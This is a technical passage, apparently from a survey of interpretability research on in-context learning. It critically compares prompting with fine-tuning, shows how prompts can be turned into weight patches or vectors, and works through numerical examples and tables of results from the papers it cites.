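Their demonstration is easy to reproduce with three numbers per vector. Let the original output be *z* = (1, 0, 0). One method adds *r* = (0, √3, 0) and the other adds *r′* = (0, 0, √3). These changes are at right angles, so the correct similarity is zero. Normalising first gives a different answer:

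1. The changed outputs are (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73). Both have length 2.
2. Scaled to length one, they are (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87).
3. Subtracting *z*, which already has length one, gives (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87).
4. These two vectors have a cosine of 0.25.

The similarity comes from the first entry. Both changes made the output longer, so scaling it back to length one shrank the original component from 1 to 0.5. The subtraction then gave both a shared change of −0.5. Deutch and colleagues got the same score of 1/4 using random vectors with many entries, because such vectors are almost at right angles to one another.

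The size of the error depends on the size of the changes. If each change makes the output *s* times as long and is at right angles to both the original output and the other change, the same calculation gives

cosine = ½(1 − 1/s)

The false similarity is only about 0.002 when the changes are a tenth as long as the original output, but it approaches 0.5 when they are very long. Two unrelated changes that are each 1.24 times as long as the original output would score 0.186, the average that Dai and colleagues reported for the smaller model. The normalised score therefore can't be used to distinguish a real similarity from two large, unrelated changes, though this match doesn't prove that their result was entirely an artefact.

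Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The average was 0.187 with normalisation, almost exactly the original figure, but fell to 0.102 when they subtracted the raw outputs instead. The random updates in the original study did not reveal the problem because they scored about zero, so they evidently shared no noticeable component with the prompt's update.

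### The untrained baseline

Even the lower figure should be compared with something better than random vectors. Deutch and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, with the same prompts and fine-tuning examples, on two models that had never learned to use examples. One had only random weights, and the other kept the trained embeddings, vocabulary matrix and layer normalisations but had random weights everywhere else. For both models, they computed SimAOU from the raw outputs. MR is another set of film reviews, and the Subj task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective.

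| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisations only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| No training | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The fully trained model scored higher than the others only on CB, a very small data set. A model with random weights can't learn from examples in its prompt, so if it scores as high as the trained model, the trained model's score isn't evidence of implicit fine-tuning.

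It is unclear why an untrained model scores above zero. Both updates depend on the same examples and pass through the same output matrix, which may be enough to align them slightly. Deutch and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the untrained model's score can still be subtracted as a baseline.

Their results for attention weights were less one-sided. They measured how prompting and fine-tuning changed the last token's attention scores for the question's own words. The mean similarity between the two changes was 0.22 in the trained model, 0.15 in the random one and 0.10 in the one with trained embeddings. Most of the trained model's advantage came from SST5, where its similarity was 0.31 and the other two models' was 0.05 or less. Training may therefore make the effects of prompting and fine-tuning somewhat more alike in attention weights, without doing the same to a matching degree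 in attention outputs.

Any comparison of two difference vectors should therefore subtract the raw outputs before taking a cosine, and repeat the measurement on an untrained model with the same architecture. Comparing two fine-tuning runs with different settings also helps show how high the score could reasonably go. Their cosine may itself be well below one, in which case a low score for prompting is weaker evidence that prompting and training change the outputs differently.

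### Layer causality

There is also a structural reason to expect a mismatch. A prompt's effect on layer 5 depends only on the layers up to and including layer 5, a restriction that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 travels back from the final prediction through every later layer. Replacing the weights of layer 20 with random numbers would therefore leave the prompt's difference vector at layer 5 unchanged, but would change the one from fine-tuning.

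They then designed a version of gradient descent that respects it:

1. At each layer, take the vector after attention and apply the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token.
2. Compute the loss of that prediction.
3. Change only this layer's weights to reduce the loss, and treat the layer's input as fixed.
4. Do this for all layers, then move on to the next token.

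On the same model and six data sets, this raised the average SimAOU from 0.102 to 0.167. The score rose on five sets, for example from 0.06 to 0.18 on Subj, but fell from 0.18 to 0.13 on AGNews.

The improvement only weakly supports the view that a learning process inside the forward pass would have to work layer by layer. The scores remain low, and on MR and Subj the model with trained embeddings scored slightly higher with ordinary gradient descent. The layer-by-layer method also produced much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both methods, so part of the gain may come from stronger updates rather than from layer causality itself.

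They also compared the two kinds of gradient descent. The cosine between their updates was only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most data sets, roughly the same as the similarity between either of them and prompting. So two procedures that both learn from examples by gradient descent can change attention outputs in quite different directions. A low SimAOU therefore rules out a close match with one particular training procedure, but not with every process that someone might call learning.

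### Order and predictions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether prompting is equivalent to training by comparing how example order affects each. If prompting is equivalent to a training algorithm, reordering the examples must change both results by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all examples, so their order has no effect. A prompted model's output does depend on order, because the causal mask lets tokens in later examples attend to earlier examples but not the reverse.

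Deutch and colleagues replied that training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, removes this contradiction. But Shen and colleagues also measured how much order affects two training methods that can depend on it, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In LLaMA-7B, across ten orders of eight AGNews examples, order affected prompting considerably more than it affected either method.

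They then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. The overlap was consistently smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This is good evidence that prompting and ordinary fine-tuning give different predictions. It does not show that prompting is unlike gradient descent in general, because most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training lengths also had little overlap.

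The fine-tuned models had probably overfitted. Shen and colleagues trained them for 200 passes through at most eight examples, whereas Dai and colleagues used each example once. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST2 with eight examples, and 69% and 75% with 512. Comparing prompted and fine-tuned models at equal accuracy would separate the effect of the method from the effect of accuracy.

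### Newer language models

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, also compared attention outputs, using Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the same examples used in the prompt, then compared the outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models on 100 test questions from several data sets. Their definition of the output excludes the residual connection. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but not in the middle ones.

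This comparison uses raw outputs rather than differences, so it has the opposite problem from SimAOU with normalisation. If two unrelated changes are each a tenth as long as the original output, the changed outputs have a cosine of 0.99 because both still consist mostly of the original. Similar outputs in the first and last layers may therefore mean only that neither method changed them much. Low similarity in the middle layers is more informative, because it means that at least one method changed the output a lot and the other did not make the same change. The fine-tuned output may still have moved part of the way towards the prompted one, which only a comparison with the unmodified model would show.

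Mishra and colleagues also trained models directly to reproduce the prompt's attention outputs without the prompt. The loss was the distance between the outputs in the two cases, and the researchers could follow this with ordinary fine-tuning. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B-Base had the following accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 85.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2% |
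| Training on the prompt's attention outputs | 82.7% |
| Training on the attention outputs, then ordinary fine-tuning | 90.4% |

This extra training stage would add little if ordinary fine-tuning already produced the same attention outputs as a prompt, so its success suggests that some setting of the weights can imitate much of the prompt's effect, but that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't find it. The imitation is sometimes poor. On science questions that required a written answer, the model scored 37.5% with examples in the prompt, but only 6.9% after training on the attention outputs alone.

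The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost at right angles to those from training on attention outputs. This is only weak evidence of two separate mechanisms, because the changes had rank 8, and two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.4%. Unrelated training runs would give near-zero overlap, and different weight changes can have similar effects on the output, so the accuracies are better evidence than the angles.

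*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) provides the kind of baseline that SimAOU lacked. It compares a text prompt optimised by a program called GEPA with two methods that train vectors by gradient descent: prompt tuning, which places trained vectors before the text, and prefix-tuning. At the first generated token, the shift that the text prompt caused at block 25 had a median cosine of 0.18 with the shift from prompt tuning and 0.20 with the shift from prefix-tuning. The shifts from the two trained methods had a cosine of 0.46 with each other.

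All three methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so the comparison doesn't test fine-tuning, and the figures come from a single random seed. Still, 0.46 is a more realistic upper reference point than 1 for the similarity between two similar ways of learning the same task. By that standard, a similarity of 0.2 is modest but not negligible. Repeating SimAOU on current models, with raw differences, an untrained baseline and a second training method, would test the question more directly.

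### Gradient descent on a smaller model

These experiments all concern fine-tuning the language model itself. In much of the theory, the claim is instead that a transformer's forward pass can carry out gradient descent on a much smaller model, such as a linear formula with a few coefficients. These coefficients are only implicit in the transformer's internal vectors, and the transformer's own weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how to choose the weights of a linear attention layer so that it carries out gradient descent for linear regression.

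Dherin and colleagues give a version that connects the idea to the difference vector. Each example is a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the question is the token (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown answer. The weights are as follows:

- Each token's value vector is the token itself.
- The key of an example is (−ηxᵢ, 0), where η is the learning rate.
- The query is (x, 0).
- In place of the MLP there is a single matrix with one row, (ω₀, −1), where ω₀ is the initial guess for the coefficient.

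Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the initial guess is ω₀ = 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is x = 3. Without the examples, the layer outputs the question's own value, (3, 0), and the prediction is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The examples have dot products of −0.3 and −0.6 with the query, so the difference vector is

δ = −0.3(1, 2) − 0.6(2, 4) = (−1.5, −3)

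The attention output becomes (1.5, −3), and the prediction is 0.5 × 1.5 + 3 = 3.75.

Explicit gradient descent gives the same result. The squared-error loss for an example is ½(ωxᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is (ωxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At ω = 0.5, the two gradients are −1.5 and −6, which sum to −7.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises ω to 0.5 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.25, so the prediction for x = 3 is 1.25 × 3 = 3.75. The difference vector therefore contains exactly the information needed for one step of least-squares descent. The correct answer is 6, so one step removes only part of the error.

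This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text produces them. Shen and colleagues stress this limitation and note that supporting experiments usually train transformers on the regression task itself, with sequences made up entirely of examples. A language model instead learns to use examples by training on varied text that nobody arranged for that purpose.

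They also object that the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the internal vectors can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that performs the same computation. Their point about the learning rate is more serious, because the construction divides that rate by the number of examples without an explanation of how the model would set this number for prompts of different lengths.

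Kaneko and Baldwin (*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, 2026) extend this kind of argument to prompts that contain earlier answers together with their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, an algorithm for training on rewards. In several language models, they found that attention weights correlated strongly with the scores and that the output shifted towards high-scoring answers. These findings show that the models use the scores, but a model could do so without a learned version of REINFORCE, for instance by copying from answers with high numbers beside them.

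### Every token as a gradient step

A third meaning of gradient descent comes from the token-patch, the change to the MLP weights that reproduces the prompt's effect for one query token. Dherin and colleagues compute a patch for the first prompt token, then for the first two, and so on. The patches form a sequence of weight matrices, and each new token changes the matrix by

W_{i+1} − W_i = W₀(A(c₁, …, c_{i+1}, x) − A(c₁, …, c_i, x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

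The bracketed term is the marginal change that token i + 1 makes to the attention output. In the worked example with two prompt tokens, these changes are (−0.67, 0.67) and (0.17, 0.08).

To present this as gradient descent, Dherin and colleagues set the learning rate to 1/‖A(x)‖² and define a new loss for each token, chosen so that its gradient is the matrix the formula requires. They note that any sequence built by addition can be described this way. The description is therefore not evidence of learning. For example, temperatures of 5, 3 and 10 degrees on successive days can be described as two steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, on the losses 2*T* and −7*T*.

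The losses are linear in the weights, unlike the loss in real training. A linear loss has no minimum and a constant gradient, so the steps don't get smaller as the predictions improve. In least-squares regression, the gradient does shrink with the error, reaching zero when the fit is perfect.

The sequence is also not unique. In an appendix, Dherin and colleagues transfer the tokens to the weights from the front of the prompt, removing each token from the context as they go. For the same worked example, with the matrix *W* from the token-patch calculation, the two procedures end with these matrices:

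| Procedure | First row | Second row | Result for the query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tokens to the patch one by one | (1, 0) | (0.75, 1) | (1, 0.75) |
| Transfer tokens from the front of the prompt | (1, −0.4) | (0.75, 1.1) | (1, 0.75) |

Both reproduce the prompt's effect on the query token exactly. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which learning path it supposedly followed.

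Dherin and colleagues agree that the interesting part is the marginal changes, not the gradient form. To show that these changes reflect real learning, they compared the patches with explicit fine-tuning in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Each input had two numbers, and each prompt contained up to 100 examples. For every additional example, they computed the new patch and took one fine-tuning step on the MLP's first matrix. The test loss fell similarly under both methods, and they report that the two kinds of weight update were highly aligned.

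The algebra doesn't guarantee this result, since a patch needn't resemble a gradient from training. But the model was trained specifically to solve such regression problems from examples, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that reads film reviews. Dherin and colleagues also don't report the alignment for an untrained model. That baseline would be especially useful here because, with inputs this small, unrelated updates may have fewer ways to differ than in a language model.

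Their experiment also can't confirm or contradict SimAOU. Because the model has only one layer and fine-tuning changes only the MLP, the attention output without the prompt is the same before and after training. The difference vector for training is zero, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. Fine-tuning and a prompt could produce the same answer in such a model even though only the prompt changes the attention output.

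### Attention and recurrent layers

Dherin and colleagues used the same method to compare attention with a recurrent layer, which carries a single state forward from token to token. They trained both kinds of model on linear regression and measured how much each additional example changed the patch. The changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed large and irregular with the recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues take this to explain why standard recurrent networks are worse at learning from examples.

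The formula for softmax attention suggests a simpler explanation for why the changes shrink. An attention head computes a weighted average, and a new item affects a long average less than a short one. Adding a token to the context changes the head's output by the token's weight times the difference between its value and the previous output. If all tokens have equal scores, the tenth prompt token has a weight of 1/11 and the hundredth a weight of 1/101. The changes shrink whether or not the examples teach the model anything. The state of a recurrent layer is not an average of this kind, so a late token can still change it considerably.

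In the least-squares construction for linear attention, every example contributes its gradient at the initial coefficient, however many examples came before it. The marginal changes don't shrink as the prompt grows, even though this is the one case in which the prompt's effect is exactly a step of gradient descent. Shrinking changes are therefore neither necessary for learning nor sufficient to show it. An attention layer with random weights would be a simple control, because if its marginal changes also shrink, the smooth curve comes from the softmax rather than from what the model has learned.

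## Can one vector stand for a prompt whatever the question?

A difference vector measures a prompt's effect at one query token. If the same vector worked for every question, a user could compute it once for the five example reviews, delete the examples and add the vector each time a new review arrived. With softmax attention this can't work exactly, because the difference changes with the query token. Researchers have found several approximations that work well for some kinds of prompt and badly for others.

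### Why the difference changes with the question

The same-input difference for one head is λ(o_prompt − o_rest). The prompt's keys and values are the same for every question, but each question has its own query and values, so the prompt share λ, the weights within o_prompt and the vector o_rest can all differ between questions.

In the worked example, the two prompt tokens have the values (0, 1) and (1, 1). The query token's output without the prompt is (1, 0), and its difference vector is (−0.5, 0.75). Now suppose that a second query token has the output (1, 1) without the prompt. Its score is 0 for itself, 0 for the first prompt token and ln 2 for the second. The prompt share is still 0.75, but o_prompt is now (0.67, 1), so

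δ = 0.75 ((0.67, 1) − (1, 1)) = (−0.25, 0)

The token-patch for the first query token has the rows (−1, 0) and (0.75, 0). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives a shift of (−1, 0.75), the same as for (1, 0), but the correct shift for the second token is Wδ = (−0.5, 0). The patch gives the same shift to every output whose first entry is 1, whatever difference the prompt would make.

The prompt's own keys and values in all layers can replace the prompt exactly for every question, but this key-value cache grows with the prompt. It is harder to tell whether something of fixed size could replace the prompt.

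### Exact conversion with linear attention

In linear attention, the prompt contributes the same fixed-size matrix, Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ, for every query, so a model could store this matrix and drop the prompt.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, first tried to absorb this matrix into the existing key and value weights. A simple case rules that out. If all the vectors of the question are zero, then its keys and values are zero too, however the weights change. The prompt's matrix is generally not zero, so no change to these weights can supply it for every question. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each head a new parameter, *B*, which they add to the question's own matrix:

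output = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ + B) q

Setting *B* to the prompt's matrix makes the conversion exact for all questions. The method also covers some linear designs that divide the output by a normalising term, under three conditions:

- The model is causal, so the question can't change the prompt's keys and values.
- Position codes depend on the distance between tokens. Absolute codes would need an extra correction.
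- The normalising term is a sum of one part from the prompt and one from the question. The model then stores the prompt's part as a second new parameter.

A 12-layer linear model that had to continue patterns from its prompt was 99.95% accurate with the prompt, 2.23% accurate without it and 99.95% accurate after conversion.

Softmax attention doesn't allow this, because its weights depend on exp(*q* · *k*), which can't be written exactly as a dot product between a finite list of features computed from *q* and one computed from *k*. Chen and colleagues used an approximation to convert prompts for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Dropping the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56% in relative terms, and the converted prompt reduced this error to 9.17%, which is still more than half. In one example, the prompt was a sentence about the birthplace of Bill Gates, and the model had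 to continue "He is the CEO of". The converted model wrote "Microsoft", while the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange, so some of the prompt's content survived the conversion.

### The best single vector

For softmax models, an experimenter can measure the difference vectors δ₁ to δₙ for a set of query tokens, called the calibration set, and look for the vector *v* that is closest to all of them. The total squared error is

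Σ ‖v − δᵢ‖²

and its gradient is 2 Σ (v − δᵢ). The gradient is zero when *v* is the mean of the differences.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) call this mean a thought vector in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They argue that it explains why steering works, since steering vectors are often averages of differences between two sets of activations. The derivation explains why the mean is better than any other constant, but it doesn't show that a constant is good enough, because the mean is the best constant for any set of vectors, even unrelated ones.

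That depends on how much the differences vary. Their average squared length splits into two parts:

average of ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖mean‖² + average of ‖δᵢ − mean‖²

Suppose a third query token has the output (0, 1) without the prompt and equal scores for all three tokens. Its prompt share is 0.67, and its difference vector is (0.33, 0), which points the opposite way from the second token's. The mean of the three differences is (−0.14, 0.25), and its squared length is 25% of their average squared length, so most of the prompt's effect is specific to the question. This percentage is easy to compute, and reporting it with a mean vector would show how much the vector leaves out.

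### The best single matrix

A matrix can give different outputs different shifts. The best fixed change *M* to the MLP's first matrix minimises

Σ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

where *aᵢ* is the output without the prompt for query token *i*. (In a block with a residual connection and normalisation, *aᵢ* stands for the complete input to the MLP, and *δᵢ* in this formula for the change in that input.) Setting the gradient to zero gives

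M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ) Z⁻¹, with Z = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ

*Z* has an inverse only if the outputs span the whole space, which requires at least as many query tokens as the vectors have entries. With fewer tokens, infinitely many matrices fit equally well. Ridge regression makes the solution unique by penalizing the size of *M*.

The following table applies three matrices to the three query tokens of the example.

| Output without the prompt | Correct shift | Token-patch for the first token | Matrix fitted to the first two tokens | Matrix fitted to all three |
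|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | (−1, 0.75) | (−1, 0.75) | (−1.06, 0.50) |
| (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.44, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) | (0.67, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.75) | (0.61, −0.25) |

The matrix fitted to two tokens predicts their shifts exactly but gets the third token's shift wrong. The exact fit was guaranteed, because in two dimensions some matrix maps any two independent outputs to any two shifts, even random ones. The same holds for 2,000 query tokens in a model with 2,000 entries per vector. If the calibration set includes the third token, no matrix fits all three shifts exactly, and the best one misses each by about 0.26.

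A fitted patch therefore needs a test on new queries. Dherin and colleagues tested this with a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted the patch to between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. With few queries, the error was much lower on the queries used for fitting than on the new ones. As the number of fitting queries grew, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the original model with its prompt.

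In linear regression, one hidden vector determines the correct answer to every query, so a single matrix can express everything a model could learn from the prompt. That makes it a more favourable case for a fixed patch than a prompt of five film reviews, which doesn't define such a simple rule.

### Thought patches in a language model

Mazzawi and colleagues moved from this toy setting to the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Their thought patch combines a mean vector with fitted matrices in every layer:

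1. Run the original model on the instruction, a text and the answer. Record the vectors after attention in every layer.
2. Run the patched model on the same text and answer without the instruction, and record the vectors after attention in the first layer.
3. Compute the mean difference and the least-squares matrices. Add them to that layer's weights, multiplied by a step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer, using the weights patched so far.

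In Gemma, the vectors after attention include the residual connection. Since step 4 uses patched weights, the state entering layer 20 should resemble the one in the full run. With a step size of one, the measured difference is therefore closer to a same-input difference than to a re-run difference.

The patches came from only 5 or 10 example texts per task. For detoxification, the model had to rewrite an offensive sentence politely without changing its meaning.

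| Task and measure | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words, similarity to the correct word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words, similarity to the correct word | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Matching countries and capitals, accuracy | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Detoxification, remaining toxicity | 6.7% | 6.2% |
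| Detoxification, similarity to a polite reference | 68.1% | 62.2% |

The original sentences had a toxicity of 90.5%, so the patch clearly had a large effect. The other results are less clear. For arithmetic, Mazzawi and colleagues report the best score from ten training steps, on a test set of only 20 problems. For translation, a separate language model judged similarity, and such scores can be fairly high even for wrong words. The results tables also leave out scores for the unpatched model without an instruction, so they don't show how much of each score comes from the patch.

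The result for capitals is surprising because the instruction contains no facts. The facts are already in the model's weights, and the instruction only has to specify the task. The drop may have occurred because the patch changes the MLPs for every token, which could disturb fact retrieval. Five examples may also have been too few.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Other methods take a vector directly from the model's activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts in which an arrow separates each input from its answer. They took the last arrow's state in a middle layer and substituted it for the arrow's state in a run without the examples. This task vector is a complete residual-stream state, with nothing subtracted. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sensibly counts a vector as successful only if accuracy with it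 exceeds accuracy without examples and comes close to accuracy with them.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a vector for a task from selected attention heads only. The researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the labels in the examples, insert the head's average output and measure how far the model recovers the correct answer. They sum the average outputs of the heads with the strongest effects to get the function vector, which they add to the residual stream in a run without examples.

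Averaging over prompts removes much of what is specific to any one question. But unlike a thought vector, a function vector still contains what the heads would output without the examples. If a head's average output is (0.9, 0.2) with the examples and (0.3, 0.4) without them, a function vector includes (0.9, 0.2), while the mean difference is (0.6, −0.2). Adding the function vector to a run that already contains (0.3, 0.4) therefore counts (0.3, 0.4) twice.

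### Shifts that depend on the question

A method can also keep part of the dependence on the query. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, start from the formula for a single head and replace the unknown terms with learned ones:

output = o_rest + λ̃ v, with λ̃ = exp(f(q)) / (exp(f(q)) + Z_R)

Each head has a learned vector *v* in place of o_prompt − o_rest, and a learned linear function *f* that estimates log Z_P from the query. Only the size of the shift therefore varies with the question. This helps if questions differ mainly in how strongly they attend to the prompt. A single *v* can't reproduce the shifts for both the second and third query tokens in the example, because their values of o_prompt − o_rest point in opposite directions.

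The training runs the original model on a question with randomly chosen examples and the modified model on the question alone. It then reduces the distance between their internal states in every layer, along with the error in the answer. In Idefics-9b, a model for images and text, the method beat a prompt with 32 examples by 3.46 percentage points on one set of questions about images and by 3.57 on another. The gain is evidence of a good training method, but because the training used 1,000 examples with correct answers, it doesn't show that a shift in a fixed direction reproduces what 32 examples do.

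Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, avoid training. They write the head's output with the prompt as

o = w o_rest + b

where *w* is 1 − λ and *b* is λo_prompt. For each head they average *w* and *b* over up to 32 questions. In a run without the examples, they multiply the head's actual output by the average *w* and add the average *b*. The model supplies o_rest afresh for each question, so only the prompt share and the retrieved values are approximate. From the second layer on, the head's output in this run also differs from the o_rest of the full run, because different states reach the layer.

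They compared this "task operator" with other methods in four models, always with eight examples. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | English to French | Letters to capitals | Reversing a sequence | Removing duplicates | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 68.8% | 100% | 67.2% | 76.6% | 90.8% |
| No examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Task vector | 49.2% | 94.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.7% |
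| Function vector | 36.7% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% |
| Task operator | 67.2% | 100% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 78.6% |

The scores are zero because, without examples, the text in the first four tasks contains only an input and the word "Output", so the model can't tell what to do with the input. A vector that only indicates "write capitals" is then enough for a nearly perfect score. Reversing a sequence is harder, because each output letter depends on a particular letter of the input.

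A theoretical result may explain why the task vector fails there. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats a task vector as a linear combination of the examples. According to Xiong and colleagues, the paper proves that vectors added in this way can express only rank-one rules. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Swapping two numbers, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), requires rank two.

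Besides depending on the question, the task operator has the advantage of acting on all tokens of the question and the answer. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words "Input" and "Output" and the punctuation around them, its accuracy on the reversing task in Qwen3-4B fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. Much of its lead over the older methods on that task therefore comes from acting on the additional tokens.

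At those fixed words, they also tested each head's mean difference without the scaling. It scored 0% on all five language and sequence tasks, while the full operator scored 67.2% on translation and 100% on capitals. In school mathematics, it scored 34.9%, below the 74.5% the model achieved with no intervention.

This apparently strong evidence against mean difference vectors may be partly due to attention sinks. Qwen models have no BOS token, so the first token of the examples may serve as the sink, and masking it gives even a nearly inactive head a large difference vector. In a separate run without the examples, the question's own first token can become the sink, so the head stays nearly inactive. Adding the mean difference then inserts a large vector where the head's output should be small, whereas multiplying that output by *w* keeps it small. Mazzawi and colleagues avoided this mismatch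 by measuring their differences against a run without the instruction. Repeating the test of Xiong and colleagues with a sink outside the prompt would show how much of the failure is due to the sink.

The operator's accuracy also depends on the size of the calibration set. In Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the set from 8 to 32 questions raised accuracy on removing duplicates from 19.5% to 28.1%, but lowered it on reversing from 56.3% to 51.6%. With the examples in the prompt, the model scored 37.5% on removing duplicates and 48.4% on reversing. Both changes brought the operator closer to the prompt's results, which suggests that averaging over more questions makes it imitate the prompt better, even when that lowers accuracy.

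### A whole prompt in place of one token

A fixed vector can have different effects on different questions if later tokens can attend to it. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compress an instruction into a single vector. They take the states of the instruction's tokens at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, use a small network to compute a weight from each state, and add up the weighted states. The resulting vector replaces the state of a meaningless placeholder token at layer 2.

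From then on, the model processes the vector like any other token's state. Each later layer computes a key and a value from it, and how much attention they receive depends on the question. The method doesn't require running the model without the prompt, because it averages over the prompt's tokens instead of measuring a difference.

The small network was trained on eight tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, while the language model stayed unchanged. On new wordings of these instructions and new questions, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with only the placeholder. On three tasks outside the training set, accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 95.0% with the full instruction and 18.5% with only the placeholder. The compression therefore keeps nearly all of the instruction's benefit on familiar tasks and a little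 over half on unfamiliar ones.

Ardoin and colleagues also trained a small transformer to produce the vector directly. The transformer is more flexible than a weighted sum, but it scored only 70.6% on the familiar tasks and 43.9% on the others. Its accuracy on the training data was 88.9%, so it had overfitted, as a matrix does when it is fitted to too few queries.

### Tasks, styles and lists of facts

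These results suggest that a fixed vector can often replace a prompt that asks for the same operation on every input, such as translation or capitalization. Mazzawi and colleagues' combination of vectors and matrices can do the same for arithmetic. The evidence on style is more limited. In their detoxification test, the compression preserved the polite tone better than the meaning of the sentence.

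Lists of facts are harder to represent with one vector. If a prompt contains 32 names with a code for each, a question about one name has to retrieve that name's code, so the vector o_prompt changes almost completely from one question to the next. The mean difference is a blend of all 32 codes. A matrix can keep the codes separate if the questions produce sufficiently different inputs to the MLP.

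Mazzawi and colleagues tested this by encoding invented dictionaries in thought patches. They asked for each entry first in the wordings they had used to compute the patch, then in new wordings. The original model always answered correctly when the dictionary was in the prompt.

| Entries in the dictionary | Patched model, same wordings | Patched model, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
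| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The patch stored most of the entries, but a new wording often failed to retrieve them. This would be expected from a least-squares fit, because a new wording changes the input *aᵢ*, and the fit only controls the patch's behaviour near the calibration inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest better regularisation. For the two largest dictionaries, they kept 40 principal components of each fitted matrix, so the patch had room for at least one direction per entry, which makes it closer to a lookup table than to a summary of the prompt.

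A single vector can hold some specific content, though. In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues compressed different school-level science questions into one vector each and gave the model only the four possible answers as text. The model chose correctly on 77% of new questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. But each vector had to hold only one short question, and the answers provided additional clues.

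They also trained a single vector to hold up to nine tasks at once, with a number in each question to select the task. Accuracy didn't clearly fall as the number of tasks grew, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. They optimised this vector directly, so the experiment shows what a vector can hold, but not that averaging a prompt's activations would produce such a vector. Long lists may therefore be difficult as much because the right vector is hard to extract as because its size is limited. None of these experiments tested prompts of many pages, where both problems could be worse.

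## Which prompt tokens, heads and layers carry the effect?

If one of the five example reviews has a wrong label, we can't tell which one from the difference vector for all five. Finding it requires a score for each token or review. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which differ mainly in how much of the model's computation they include.

### From attention weights to value vectors

The simplest score for token *j* is its attention weight αⱼ, often averaged over the heads of a layer. It ignores the token's value vector, which is why attention sinks look more important than they are. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore multiplied the weight by the length of the vector that the token supplies to the head's output:

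‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

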